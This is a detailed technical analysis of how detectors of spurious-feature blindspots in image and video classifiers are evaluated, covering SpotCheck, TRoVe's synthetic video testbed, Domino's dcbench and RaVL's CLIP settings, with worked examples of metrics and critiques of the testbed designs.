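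SpotCheck instead compares each reported group G with each true blindspot B. Blindspot precision is the share of the group that lies in the blindspot:

BP(G, B) = |G ∩ B| / |G|

Here |G| is the number of images in G, and G ∩ B is the set of images in both. A group belongs to a blindspot if this precision is at least a threshold λ_p. Blindspot recall then pools all the groups that belong to B into one set, U_B:

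BR(B) = |U_B ∩ B| / |B|

The detector covers B if this recall is at least a threshold λ_r. Pooling allows for the fact that someone who sees one group of zebras with people and another of zebras without people can conclude that the problem is zebras. Two rates summarise the results for a model:

Discovery rate = (true blindspots covered) / (all true blindspots)

False discovery rate = (reported groups that belong to no true blindspot) / (all reported groups)

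Plumb and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.8 for synthetic images and 0.5 for photographs from the COCO dataset, where finding blindspots is harder. They chose fixed thresholds because a group can beat chance and still be too mixed to interpret. They note that in some of George's published results, as few as one in seven images in a group came from the true blindspot.

### An example with three blindspots

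Suppose a classifier detects whether a photograph contains an animal. It has three blindspots: zebras (100 images in the audit set), dogs indoors (100) and cats indoors (80). A detector returns five groups, in this order:

| Group | Images | Zebras | Dogs indoors | Cats indoors | In no blindspot | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pets indoors | 150 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 0.53 (dogs) |
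| 2. Zebra herds | 50 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.96 (zebras) |
| 3. Single zebras | 45 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.89 (zebras) |
| 4. Dogs on beds | 16 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 (dogs) |
| 5. No clear theme | 40 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 0.10 (cats) |

With both thresholds at 0.8, groups 2 and 3 belong to the zebra blindspot. Together they contain 88 of its 100 images, so the detector covers it, though neither group would have been enough alone. The group of dogs on beds belongs to the blindspot for dogs indoors but contains only 15% of its images, which is too few to cover it. No group belongs to the blindspot for cats indoors. The discovery rate is therefore 1/3. Groups 1 and 5 belong to no blindspot, so the false discovery rate is 2/5.

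In practice, Plumb and colleagues calculate the false discovery rate using only as many groups from the top of the list as they need to reach the discovery rate. Otherwise they would penalise detectors for filling a quota of ten groups when a model had at most three blindspots. In the example, the first three groups cover the zebras and one of them is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate is 1/3. If the detector had ranked the two zebra groups first, the same five groups would have had a rate of zero.

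The averages also leave out models on which a detector's discovery rate is zero, so a detector that reports ten meaningless groups and nothing else on a model does not raise its average false discovery rate. Two detectors' averages may therefore cover different sets of models.

The discovery rate also depends on the thresholds. If both were 0.5, the group of indoor pets would belong to the blindspot for dogs indoors, since 80 of the group's 150 images are in that blindspot. Together with the dogs on beds, the group would bring recall for the blindspot to 0.95. The discovery rate would double to 2/3, even though the detector's output had not changed and its largest group still mixed dogs with cats.

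At the stricter threshold, the group of indoor pets counts as a false discovery, just like the group with no theme, even though 140 of its 150 images are in real blindspots. Plumb and colleagues therefore also check where the images from each blindspot the detector failed to cover ended up. Of the 80 indoor cats, 60 are in a merged group, which consists mostly of images from several blindspots. Another 4 are in an impure group, which has too many images from outside any blindspot, and the detector did not return the other 16. A developer might split the merged group by looking at its images, but could do little with the impure one.

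### Ambiguous and incomplete annotations

These measures assume that there is one correct way to divide a model's failures into blindspots, but Plumb and colleagues show that there can be more than one. Suppose an audit set has 100 images for each combination of background (grey or white) and circle (present or absent). The classifier fails on every image that has a grey background, a circle or both. The annotation might list the blindspots as "grey background" and "circle on white", while a detector divides the same failures into "circle" and "grey background without a circle".

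Both descriptions cover the same 300 images, but at a threshold of 0.8 the detector's discovery rate is zero. Half of its circle group is on grey and half on white, so the group belongs to neither recorded blindspot. Its other group belongs to "grey background" but contains only half of that blindspot's images. SpotCheck avoids such cases by requiring any two blindspots in a model to have different values for at least two of the same features.

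Computing a false discovery rate also requires knowing every blindspot. A classifier trained on photographs may have faults that nobody planted, and a group that matches no planted blindspot may be one of them. Plumb and colleagues therefore report only discovery rates for their COCO models. Precision@K has a related problem, since a detector scores lower if it ranks a real but unrecorded fault above the planted one.

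Eyuboglu and colleagues dealt with this by also simulating predictions, without training a classifier. They made errors frequent in the known slice and scattered the other errors at random, so other meaningful groups were unlikely to exist. But a simulated classifier has no internal activations, so this approach cannot test detectors such as TRoVe and PlaneSpot, which rely on the audited model's own vectors.

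### Points, percentages and averages

If one detector has a precision of 77% and another 99%, the absolute improvement is 22 percentage points and the relative improvement is 22/77, or about 29%. If a paper reports only "an improvement of 29%", the figure could be either absolute or relative. Varma and colleagues report a 28.6% improvement for TRoVe over the Confidence baseline. This appears to be relative, since the two methods' scores at K = 25 average about 99% and 77% when weighted by the number of models.

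Relative improvements depend heavily on the starting point. Even a perfect detector would improve on a 77% baseline by only 30%, while a rise from 2% to 4% is a 100% improvement. The RaVL study reports a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, random ranking, with Precision@10 rising from 21.2% to 61.8%, or about 41 points. Eyuboglu and colleagues report both absolute and relative gains, with a 12-percentage-point increase in the share of slices that Domino identified and a 105% improvement in Precision@10 for its mixture model on some kinds of slice.

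An average can also hide how results vary between models. A mean Precision@10 of 0.50 might mean that five of the top ten frames were right for every model, or that all ten were right for half the models and none for the rest. The second pattern is quite possible for a detector that ranks whole clusters, because one large cluster can fill the first ten places. Reporting the share of models on which precision exceeds a set threshold helps distinguish these cases.

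Averages are especially hard to interpret when a testbed has unequal numbers of models for different kinds of feature. The following scores are invented:

| Planted feature | Models | Older detector | Newer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 40 | 60% | 100% |
| Object | 45 | 98% | 98% |
| Colour of the circle | 15 | 60% | 100% |
| Average over all models | 100 | 77.1% | 99.1% |

The newer detector leads by 22 points on average, but it leads by 40 points on two kinds of feature and ties on the other, so the average depends on how many models of each kind the researchers included. With 80 object models and 10 of each other kind, the lead would shrink to 8 points even if each detector's scores on each kind of feature stayed the same. The TRoVe testbed has 42 background models, 46 object models and 13 colour models, and TRoVe and Confidence tie on the object models at K = 10.

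## The 101 synthetic video models

The models in the TRoVe testbed classify the movement of a blue circle. Each frame is a 60-by-60-pixel black square containing a circle 10 pixels across. The circle starts at a random position and moves towards one of the four edges, and a caption such as "moving north" gives the direction. A single frame doesn't show which way the circle is moving, so the task should require several frames. Varma and colleagues chose synthetic data because it let them train many models and control exactly what each one could learn.

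Each training dataset contains one planted red feature. In the background datasets, every pixel outside the circle turns red. In the object datasets, a red rectangle of 15 by 15 pixels appears at a random position outside the circle. In the attribute datasets, the circle itself turns red. The background makes up about 98% of the frame, the rectangle 6% and the circle 2%. These features loosely imitate cues in real videos. Li and colleagues distinguish static cues in the background, such as a golf course, from those in the foreground, such as a swimsuit in a video of swimming. They found that training methods that reduced reliance on the background still left models vulnerable to the foreground.

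Red appears in most sequences of circles moving south and in few of the others, so a model can do well on this data by learning that red means "moving south".

Sequences have 2, 3, 5 or 10 frames. For each dataset, Varma and colleagues fixed the number of frames that show the red feature, from one to all of them, and placed these frames consecutively at a random point in the sequence. In a five-frame sequence with two red frames, for example, the background might be black for one frame, red for the next two and black for the last two.

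### Measuring the planted correlation

Varma and colleagues set the strength of the correlation between red and "moving south" using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). It compares the observed counts with those expected if the two variables were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √( χ² / (n × (m − 1)) )

The sum runs over the cells of a table of counts, n is the total count, and m is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. Suppose a dataset has 400 sequences, 100 for each direction, and red appears in 95% of the sequences moving south and 5% of the others.

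| | Red | No red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving south | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other directions | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 110 | 290 | 400 |

Red appears in 110 of the 400 sequences, or 27.5%. If red were unrelated to direction, about 27.5 of the 100 sequences moving south would contain it. In fact 95 do, which is 67.5 more, and the other three cells also differ from their expected values by 67.5. So χ² = 67.5² × (1/27.5 + 1/72.5 + 1/82.5 + 1/217.5) ≈ 305. The table has two rows and two columns, so m − 1 is 1, and V = √(305/400) ≈ 0.87.

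The testbed uses V values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If, as in the example, red is missing from sequences moving south at the same rate as it appears in the others, a V of 0.7 means that red appears in about 87% of sequences moving south and 13% of the others. The rates are about 96% and 4% at a V of 0.9, and 98% and 2% at 0.95. However, different pairs of rates can give the same V. A dataset with red in 80% of the sequences moving south and in none of the others would have a V of 0.87, but red could not cause the error on any of its sequences.

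These are strong correlations. Varma and colleagues took the measure, V, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which calculates it for several datasets used to study shortcuts. V is 0.867 for Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. It is 0.493 for MetaShift, which consists of ordinary photographs, and 0.307 for hair colour and gender in the CelebA collection of faces.

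### One design for all the models

All the models have the same structure. CLIP's ViT-L/14 vision encoder turns each frame into a vector, which a small network called a projection head then transforms. Each position in the sequence has its own projection head, so a model for five-frame sequences has five. The model joins their outputs in order and passes the result through a final head, which produces one vector for the whole sequence. CLIP's text encoder supplies the vectors for the captions, and classification works as in other contrastive models.

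Training changes only the projection heads, while both CLIP encoders stay frozen. CLIP encodes each frame separately, so the models can detect movement only in the final head, which combines information about the circle's position in successive frames.

The audit set comes from the same distribution as the training data, so red is strongly correlated with "moving south" there too, which makes the errors rare. With a V of 0.95 and the balanced rates above, only about five of 250 sequences of circles moving west would contain red. In the RaVL study, however, Varma and colleagues assumed that the planted feature and the label were uncorrelated in the audit set. Both choices were justified as reflecting real-world settings, and both situations do occur, since a developer who holds back part of the training data will inherit its correlations, while one who collects new data may not.

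### The three quality checks

Varma and colleagues put each configuration (a dataset, the model trained on it and its annotation) through three checks, all with a threshold of 20 percentage points.

The task check tests whether the task requires more than one frame. Varma and colleagues trained two models on a version of the data with no red in it. One was a temporal model, and the other used a single selected frame, an approach they took from the single-frame probe of Buch and colleagues. A configuration passed if the temporal model was at least 20 points more accurate. A configuration could therefore pass even if the single-frame model reached 60%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, as long as the temporal model reached 80%. A single frame can help because the circle's position carries some information about its direction. For example, a circle moving north will usually end up higher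 in the frame than one moving south.

The reliance check tests whether the model has learned the planted bias by comparing its accuracy on single images with and without the red feature. A model that relies on red should label most images with red "moving south", whatever the true direction, and so do badly on those from the other classes. A model passed if its accuracy on at least one class was more than 20 points lower on images with red than on images without it.

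The error check makes the same comparison for whole sequences of that class. For example, a model that correctly classifies 90% of the sequences moving west that have no red passes only if it gets fewer than 70% right when red is present. For each model that passed all three checks, the annotation records the planted feature and the class on which it causes errors.

### Which models passed

Varma and colleagues report that 101 configurations passed, but not how many they trained. Their settings allow at most 240 combinations. The four sequence lengths give 2 + 3 + 5 + 10 = 20 pairs of length and number of red frames, and each pair can have four values of V and three kinds of feature. The table compares the testbed with this full grid, so its percentages are pass rates only if the researchers trained every combination once.

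| Setting | Full grid | Testbed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background feature | 80 | 42 | 53% |
| Object feature | 80 | 46 | 58% |
| Attribute feature | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| V = 0.7 | 60 | 1 | 2% |
| V = 0.8 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| V = 0.9 | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| V = 0.95 | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| 2 frames | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| 3 frames | 36 | 17 | 47% |
| 5 frames | 60 | 34 | 57% |
| 10 frames | 120 | 37 | 31% |
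| Red in 10% of frames | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Red in 20–49% of frames | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Red in 50–79% of frames | 72 | 38 | 53% |
| Red in 80–100% of frames | 84 | 38 | 45% |

Of the 101 models, 88 have a V of 0.9 or more, higher than the value for Waterbirds. Only one model has a V of 0.7, so the testbed provides almost no evidence about correlations as weak as those in MetaShift or CelebA. It also has few models with a red circle, the least conspicuous feature, and none in which red appears in only one frame out of ten.

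The task check probably explains little of this pattern. It uses data without red, so its result should depend only on sequence length, and all four lengths appear in the testbed. Most of the missing models must therefore have failed one of the other checks, assuming Varma and colleagues trained them at all. Some may not have learned to rely on red, or may have relied on it too little to lose 20 points of accuracy on any class.

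The affected class is "moving east" for 48 models, "moving west" for 36 and "moving north" for only 17. Varma and colleagues do not discuss this imbalance. It may be because north is the opposite of south, while east and west are not, so a model that partly relies on movement is less likely to classify a red circle as "moving south" when it moves north.

### The results

Varma and colleagues compared TRoVe with four other detectors and a random ordering of the frames. The table gives the average Precision@10 and R-precision, as percentages, for each kind of feature.

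| Detector | Background, P@10 | Object, P@10 | Attribute, P@10 | Background, R-prec. | Object, R-prec. | Attribute, R-prec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.7 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| Domino | 48.6 | 52.2 | 63.1 | 19.7 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| George | 45.5 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
| Distilling Failures | 62.9 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 62.3 |
| Confidence | 61.0 | 97.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 78.0 | 52.5 |
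| TRoVe | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 89.3 |

For every background and attribute model, all of TRoVe's top ten frames showed the planted feature. For the 46 object models, its average score was 97.8% at K = 10, 25 and 100. One complete failure and 45 perfect lists would give this average (45/46 = 97.8%). Such an all-or-nothing pattern is plausible because TRoVe ranks whole clusters.

The perfect score for attribute features is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 13 models. A detector that succeeded on 80% of such models would get all 13 right about one time in 18.

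TRoVe's 28.6% relative improvement over Confidence is about 22 percentage points. At K = 10, all of this lead comes from the 55 background and attribute models, where TRoVe is about 40 points ahead. On the object models, the two methods tie at K = 10, but TRoVe has a higher R-precision (92.8% against 78.0%). TRoVe did well at all four sequence lengths, while Confidence did considerably worse on longer sequences.

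Varma and colleagues do not explain why Confidence finds red rectangles so much more reliably than red backgrounds. Confidence ignores whether an answer is right, but this cannot fully explain the difference because it applies equally to all three kinds of feature.

They also tested how well TRoVe works when it ranks clusters by the static bias score alone, without the error contribution score.

| Ranking | P@10 | P@25 | P@100 | R-precision |
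|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static bias score alone | 76.2 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Both scores | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 93.2 |

The static bias score alone does about as well at the top of the list as Confidence, whose Precision@10 averages 77.4% over all 101 models. Clustering still seems to help further down, where the static bias score has an R-precision of 78.2% compared with 67.0% for Confidence. But TRoVe's entire lead at K = 10 depends on adding the error contribution score, so it is important to know whether the testbed favours that score.

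### The overlap between the filter and the score

The error check and the error contribution score both compare accuracy on a class with and without a feature, but the error contribution score uses a cluster in place of the labelled feature. If TRoVe puts all the red frames in their own cluster, and both calculations use the same sequences, the two numbers are identical. The red cluster in every model of the testbed would then have an error contribution score above 0.20, because Varma and colleagues discarded all the models with lower results on the error check.

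The RaVL results suggest that this kind of overlap can affect a comparison. Varma and colleagues used a similar filter and raised its threshold from 10 to 40 points. RaVL, which ranks clusters by differences in accuracy, improved from a Precision@10 of 61.8% to 91.1%. Spurious-Aware Detection, the only other method that relies on such differences, improved from 20.0% to 42.0%. The other three got worse, with Distilling Failures falling from 20.1% to 1.5%, George from 19.3% to 7.7% and Domino from 17.1% to 9.0%. Part of the decline is explained by the planted features being less common in the stricter subsets, since random ordering also got worse. Even so, any method that works should find a stronger bias more easily.

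The best defence of the filter is that it follows from the definition of an error-inducing feature. Researchers have to measure the drop in accuracy to establish the ground truth. TRoVe's task is also harder, because the filter uses labels that identify the red frames, while TRoVe has to find them by clustering and then rank their cluster above all the others, which a high error contribution score does not guarantee.

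The results on the 101 synthetic models are a good reason to accept that TRoVe can find a bias with a large effect. They don't show whether it can find biases with smaller effects, because the filter removes those. For example, the tree bias in VideoCLIP-XL lowers accuracy on "swinging on something" by 16.7 points, so it would have failed the error check.

The testbed also seems to have no good decoys, meaning features that accompany errors without causing them, which the static bias score is meant to rule out. The researchers insert red themselves, and the circle's movement itself is no harder to judge in the red sequences, so any large drop in accuracy is very likely due to red. The error contribution score might therefore do nearly as well alone as both scores do together, but Varma and colleagues did not test it alone.

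The researchers could easily add a decoy by inserting a green rectangle equally often in all four classes and making the circle move a shorter distance whenever the rectangle is present. The model would make more errors on sequences with green, but nothing in the data would link green to a particular direction. A detector that ranked green above red would therefore be picking up difficulty rather than bias.

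### A ceiling on the methods that rank sequences

Domino, George and Distilling Failures rank whole sequences, which limits the precision of the frame lists that Varma and colleagues derived from their rankings. If red appears in two of the five frames in each sequence, the top ten frames come from two sequences and include at most four red ones. Even a perfect ranking would then have a Precision@10 of 0.40.

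The proportion of red frames in each configuration gives a rough limit for the whole testbed. Red fills between 20% and 40% of an affected sequence in 25 of the models, between 50% and 70% in 38, and at least 80% in the other 38. A method that always ranked affected sequences first would therefore have an average precision between 54% and 74%.

The random baseline gives a closer estimate of the ceiling. Its R-precision averages 17.4%, which should be close to the share of all frames that show red. With the balanced rates used earlier, the values of V imply that about 27% of sequences contain red. The ceiling is therefore about 65% (0.174/0.27), the average share of frames that show red in those sequences.

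Distilling Failures had an average Precision@10 of 62.6%. If the estimate is right, Distilling Failures ranked sequences with the planted feature highest for almost every model. Its lower score would then come from the other frames in those sequences, not from a failure to detect the bias.

In defence of the comparison, finding the right frames is useful in itself. Someone who sees red in only four of ten frames may not recognise the problem, especially with a feature less obvious than a red background. Varma and colleagues also call their adaptation of these methods naive. The ceiling does not apply to Confidence, TRoVe's closest rival, which ranks individual frames, so it does not affect TRoVe's lead over that method.

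R-precision further disadvantages methods that concentrate on errors. It counts every red frame in the audit set, and roughly nine out of ten sequences containing red move south, which the model usually classifies correctly. TRoVe's clusters combine frames from all classes, so its list for "moving west" can include red frames from sequences moving south. Otherwise, its R-precision of 95% on background models would be impossible. A method that lists misclassified sequences first may soon run out of red ones. This could be why Domino's precision on background models falls from 48.6% at K = 10 to 32.4% at K = 100, and its R-precision of 19.7% is barely better than chance.

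### The lists and models that the test leaves out

Scoring only TRoVe's list for the annotated class may make little difference in this testbed. Red is rare in the three classes other than "moving south", so a model that relies on red will probably make errors on all three, and the red cluster may well be at or near the top of each class's list.

The list for "moving south" would be a more interesting test. A model that relies on red to recognize this class is likely to misclassify the few sequences that lack it. The detector might then report a cluster of plain black frames as a cause of errors on the class. These errors would be a real consequence of the bias, but a developer could easily mistake them for a separate problem with black backgrounds. Scoring this list would require deciding in advance whether such a report counts as correct.

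Varma and colleagues must already have trained some models without a planted bias, because the task check required temporal models trained without any red. Running TRoVe on these models could be used to count false alarms, and would show how high its scores can get without a planted bias. Some high scores might not be false alarms, because a model could learn a real shortcut from the circle's position.

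Models that failed the reliance check would make even better controls, because their training data contains the same correlation but they show little sign of relying on it. A detector that reported red as a bias for these models would be responding to the audit set rather than to the model. If the researchers trained the full grid, up to 139 discarded models could be available for this test.

A first study can reasonably concentrate on finding biases that exist, since a detector that cannot find them is useless however few false alarms it raises. But developers also need to know how far to trust a reported bias. Testing the detector on unbiased models would show how many false alarms get past the cut-offs that Varma and colleagues used on released models.

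### One vivid feature and one frozen encoder

Almost nothing varies in these videos except the circle's position and whether something is red. A clustering algorithm therefore has few ways to divide the frames, and the planted feature is likely to get its own cluster. Frames from real videos differ in lighting, camera angle, clothing and much else, any of which could dominate the clusters instead.

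The attribute models are the best evidence that TRoVe can find small features, since the red circle covers only about 2% of the frame and TRoVe found it in all 13 models. But these 13 were selected, and the projection heads can only learn from what the frozen CLIP encoder represents. The models that passed are therefore probably those in which red circles stood out clearly in the vectors, which would also have made the circles easier to cluster.

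The 101 models are also less varied than their number suggests, because they share an encoder. They differ in their training data and projection heads, but they all start from the same representation of each frame. If CLIP separates red from black unusually well, every model benefits. Even a much smaller second set of models with a different encoder would test whether the results depend on CLIP.

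Freezing a frame may also raise the static bias score in this design. When red appears in two of the five frames during training, the model never receives a sequence with five red frames. TRoVe's frozen clips repeat the red frame five times, so each of the five projection heads passes on a signal that the model associates with "moving south". The model's confidence may therefore be higher than it was for the original sequence with two red frames. A video encoder that combines information from different frames earlier could respond to a frozen clip quite differently.

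Freezing the encoders makes a large testbed feasible, because only the projection heads are trained and each model needs just one graphics processor. TRoVe's method is not specific to CLIP, and Varma and colleagues later applied it to released models with other designs.

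## Image models with labelled features in real photographs and scans

Two older testbeds take most of their features from real photographs and medical recordings instead of synthetic videos. Eyuboglu and colleagues built one in 2022 to test Domino, and Varma and colleagues built the other in 2024 to test RaVL. Varma and colleagues acknowledge in the TRoVe study that both influenced the design of the 101 video models.

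Most of the features in these testbeds are things people had already labelled, such as hair colour or a couch, which makes the tests more realistic. But the labels cover only part of what a picture shows, and a model can fail because of something unlabelled.

### How the Domino testbed creates failures

Eyuboglu and colleagues looked through published reports of models that failed on particular groups and found three common causes. Their testbed recreates each cause by sampling from existing datasets.

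A rare slice is a subclass that makes up 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. For example, a model might classify most vehicles well but fail on tractors because it was trained on few of them. A noisy-label slice is a subclass in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong, which can happen when annotators disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

A correlation slice contains the examples that go against a correlation in the data. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain rather than the lung. It then tends to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and to report them in patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. These two groups of patients make up the slice.

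To create a correlation of strength r between a label y and an attribute c, Eyuboglu and colleagues select n examples so that the number with both is

n_both = r × (n − 1) × s_y × s_c + (n_y × n_c) / n

Here n_y and n_c are the numbers of examples with the label and with the attribute, and s_y and s_c are the standard deviations of the two variables when coded as 0 and 1. The last term is the number of examples expected to have both if the two were unrelated. Suppose half of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung and half show a drain. Both standard deviations are about 0.5, so for r = 0.6 the formula gives about 400 X-rays that show both.

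| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 400 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 100 | 400 |

The slice is the 200 X-rays that show only one of the two. For two yes-or-no variables, Cramér's V equals the absolute value of r, so the Domino correlations can be compared with those of the video models. The Domino correlations run from 0.2 to 0.8, whereas 88 of the 101 video models have a V of 0.9 or more.

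For each image dataset, the researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, from random starting weights. They used a different network to detect seizures in 12-second EEG recordings of brain activity. They counted a setting as valid if the model's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on the slice than on the other examples.

| Source | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
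|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CelebA and ImageNet) | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

Only the 706 correlation settings involve anything like a shortcut, because a model that has seen too few tractors or learned from wrong labels need not rely on a misleading feature.

Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, while no earlier method found it in more than 23%. A slice counted as found if one of the detector's groups matched it with precision above a set threshold. On the photographs, Domino's first phrase describing the slice was the right name or a synonym for 41.0% of correlation slices, 39.0% of noisy-label slices and 34.7% of rare slices.

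Researchers still use this testbed, which its makers released as dcbench. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes it as a collection of 1,235 trained models. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) used 886 publicly available settings to test a newer detector, MCSD. It looks for high-loss images that lie close together in CLIP's vector space. MCSD had a mean Precision@10 of 47.4% on correlation slices, 61.1% on rare slices and 60.6% on noisy-label slices. It beat Domino on all three.

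Domino also did worst on correlation slices in this comparison, although Eyuboglu and colleagues had found rare slices hardest overall. In the public settings, all the correlation slices come from CelebA's photographs of faces and all the others come from ImageNet, so it is unclear whether the type of slice or the dataset made them harder to find.

### Failures that nobody labelled

A detector can score low on a trained model even when its reports are correct. The model may have a real fault that the researchers did not plant, and if no label describes that fault, the detector gets no credit for reporting it.

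Yu and colleagues found a likely example when they trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Among people without blond hair, MCSD picked out women in photographs with a vintage, twentieth-century look. The classifier was correct for 75.7% of this group, compared with 98.2% of all people without blond hair. Hair colour may be harder to judge in old photographs, but a developer would still want to know about this. None of CelebA's 40 attributes describes the style of a photograph, so a test based on those attributes would count the finding as a mistake.

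Unplanned faults can appear even in very simple data. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained models to add two handwritten digits. They planted two faults, one by colouring 90% of the pairs of ones red and the other by making pairs of twos scarce. Their detector found both, as well as a third group of examples in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and so gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. They had no ground truth for this third group, so they could judge it only by looking at the examples.

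Eyuboglu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by simulating models whose errors outside the slice are random. They set accuracy at 40% inside the slice and 75% outside it for photographs, and at 40% and 80% for medical data.

Using simulated models removes the unlabelled failures, but it also makes the test easier. Their accuracy drops by 35 or 40 points in the slice, whereas a trained model needed a drop of just over 10 points. Their errors also follow the labels exactly, so a barely visible drain affects the prediction as much as one that crosses the whole chest, which is unlikely to be true of a trained network.

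Simulated and trained models led to different conclusions about which vectors Domino should use. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared CLIP with BiT, an image network trained without text. On simulated models for photographs, Domino had a mean Precision@10 of 57.0% with CLIP's vectors, 9 points higher than with BiT's. On trained models, they found no difference.

CLIP's vectors may have led Domino to real faults in the trained models, which were then counted as misses. Or CLIP's advantage may be limited to failures that match a named concept. All the simulated failures do, but a trained network's failures may follow less tidy visual patterns. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Someone would have to look at the groups that matched no label, work out what their images have in common, and test the model on new examples of the same kind.

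Yu and colleagues propose a measure that does not require labels. They link every image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's vector space, then count the average number of links per image within a group. A high count suggests that the images have something in common. On dcbench, this measure ranked four detectors in the same order as Precision@10 did, except on correlation slices, where Domino and another detector, Spotlight, swapped places. MCSD ranked first, but it chooses its groups partly by maximising this measure. A group of similar images may also share a feature unrelated to the errors.

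### A baseline that ignores the pictures

Eyuboglu and colleagues wanted to see when more complicated methods are worth using, so they included the baseline that sorts examples only by their true and predicted labels. It did well on correlation slices in all three kinds of data, and on the photographs it outperformed Domino's mixture model.

In the X-ray example, suppose the model is right about 95% of the 800 X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a drain, or neither, but only half of the 200 that show just one. It then misses 20 of the 400 collapsed lungs with a drain and 50 of the 100 without one. Of the 70 missed cases, 50 (71%) are in the slice, which makes up only 20% of the X-rays. A list of the missed cases in random order would therefore have an expected precision of 71%.

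The baseline is much less useful for rare slices, because a small subclass may account for few of the errors on its class. Domino's mixture model had a clear advantage on these slices.

The baseline's high precision is not much help to a radiologist, who would still have to look through ten missed cases and notice that about seven have no drain. A shortcut detector's precision should therefore count as evidence that it has isolated the feature only if it exceeds the baseline's.

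### One RaVL setting from start to finish

RaVL's testbed consists of CLIP models that Varma and colleagues fine-tuned on skewed data. Each setting pairs a feature with a label that it should not predict. In one example, the feature is a person and the label is "couch". The pictures come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them.

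The researchers first select training photographs so that people and couches are strongly correlated. They then fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on these photographs and their captions, leaving the text encoder unchanged. They test the model on different photographs, in which people and couches are not correlated. For each photograph, the model chooses one label from a set of two to five, such as "couch", "bed" and "chair".

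Two gaps in accuracy determine whether the model has learned the planted correlation:

ε₁ = accuracy on couches with a person − accuracy on couches without a person

ε₂ = the largest value, over the other labels, of (accuracy without a person − accuracy with a person)

Suppose the model recognises 85% of couches with people and 60% of those without, so ε₁ is 25 points. It also recognises 80% of beds without people and 52% of those with people. The drop for chairs is smaller, so ε₂ is the 28-point drop for beds. The setting is valid if both gaps are above a threshold, which Varma and colleagues set at 10 points for the main test.

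Requiring both gaps guards against mistaking the effect of hidden objects for a learned shortcut. Someone lying on a bed hides part of it, which could lower accuracy on beds even if the model had learned no link between people and couches. But people hide parts of couches too, which would make ε₁ smaller. A model with both gaps is more accurate on couches when people are present and less accurate on something else, as one would expect if it had learned to associate people with couches. The checks on the video models tested only for drops in accuracy.

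Varma and colleagues built 520 datasets from COCO. They built another 100 from small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, using a red rectangle as the planted feature. They fine-tuned CLIP on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave 1,860 candidates, and repeated the process with a second version of CLIP. They counted a dataset only if the model passed with all three seeds.

| Pictures | Datasets | Valid settings, CLIP with ResNet-50 | Valid settings, CLIP with ResNet-101 |
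|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 100 | 129 | 162 |
| COCO photographs | 520 | 171 | 192 |

The four counts of valid settings add up to 654. There were only 100 datasets of digits and clothing, so the 129 and 162 must count each seed separately. The testbed therefore contains 218 combinations of dataset and CLIP version, each trained three times. That is still a large testbed, but three models trained on the same data provide less evidence than three trained on different data.

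The pass rates also differ greatly. Red rectangles produced a consistent bias in 43% of combinations for one version of CLIP and 54% for the other, compared with only 11% and 12% for objects in COCO photographs. CLIP usually did not learn a strong enough bias to pass even when researchers deliberately skewed real photographs. The COCO settings that passed are probably those in which the feature was unusually easy for CLIP to learn, and such features may also be easier for a detector to find.

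### RaVL's scores and the help it had

Varma and colleagues repeated the comparison with stricter thresholds for the two gaps. The table gives the mean Precision@10 as a percentage.

| Threshold for both gaps (points) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid settings | 654 | 369 | 234 | 168 |
| Random order | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| George | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
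| Distilling Failures | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Spurious-Aware Detection | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |

RaVL's reported gain of 191% over random order comes from the first column, where the four other detectors all did slightly worse than chance, so it doesn't measure RaVL's lead over a detector that works. The last column includes a stronger competitor, Spurious-Aware Detection, and RaVL's score there is 2.2 times as high.

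These averages combine artificial pictures with photographs. In the 171 settings that used COCO photographs and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, RaVL's Precision@10 was only 46.0% at the lowest threshold. RaVL clearly found the planted feature in about half of all 363 COCO settings, with precision above 60% in 192 (53%) and above 80% in 106 (29%).

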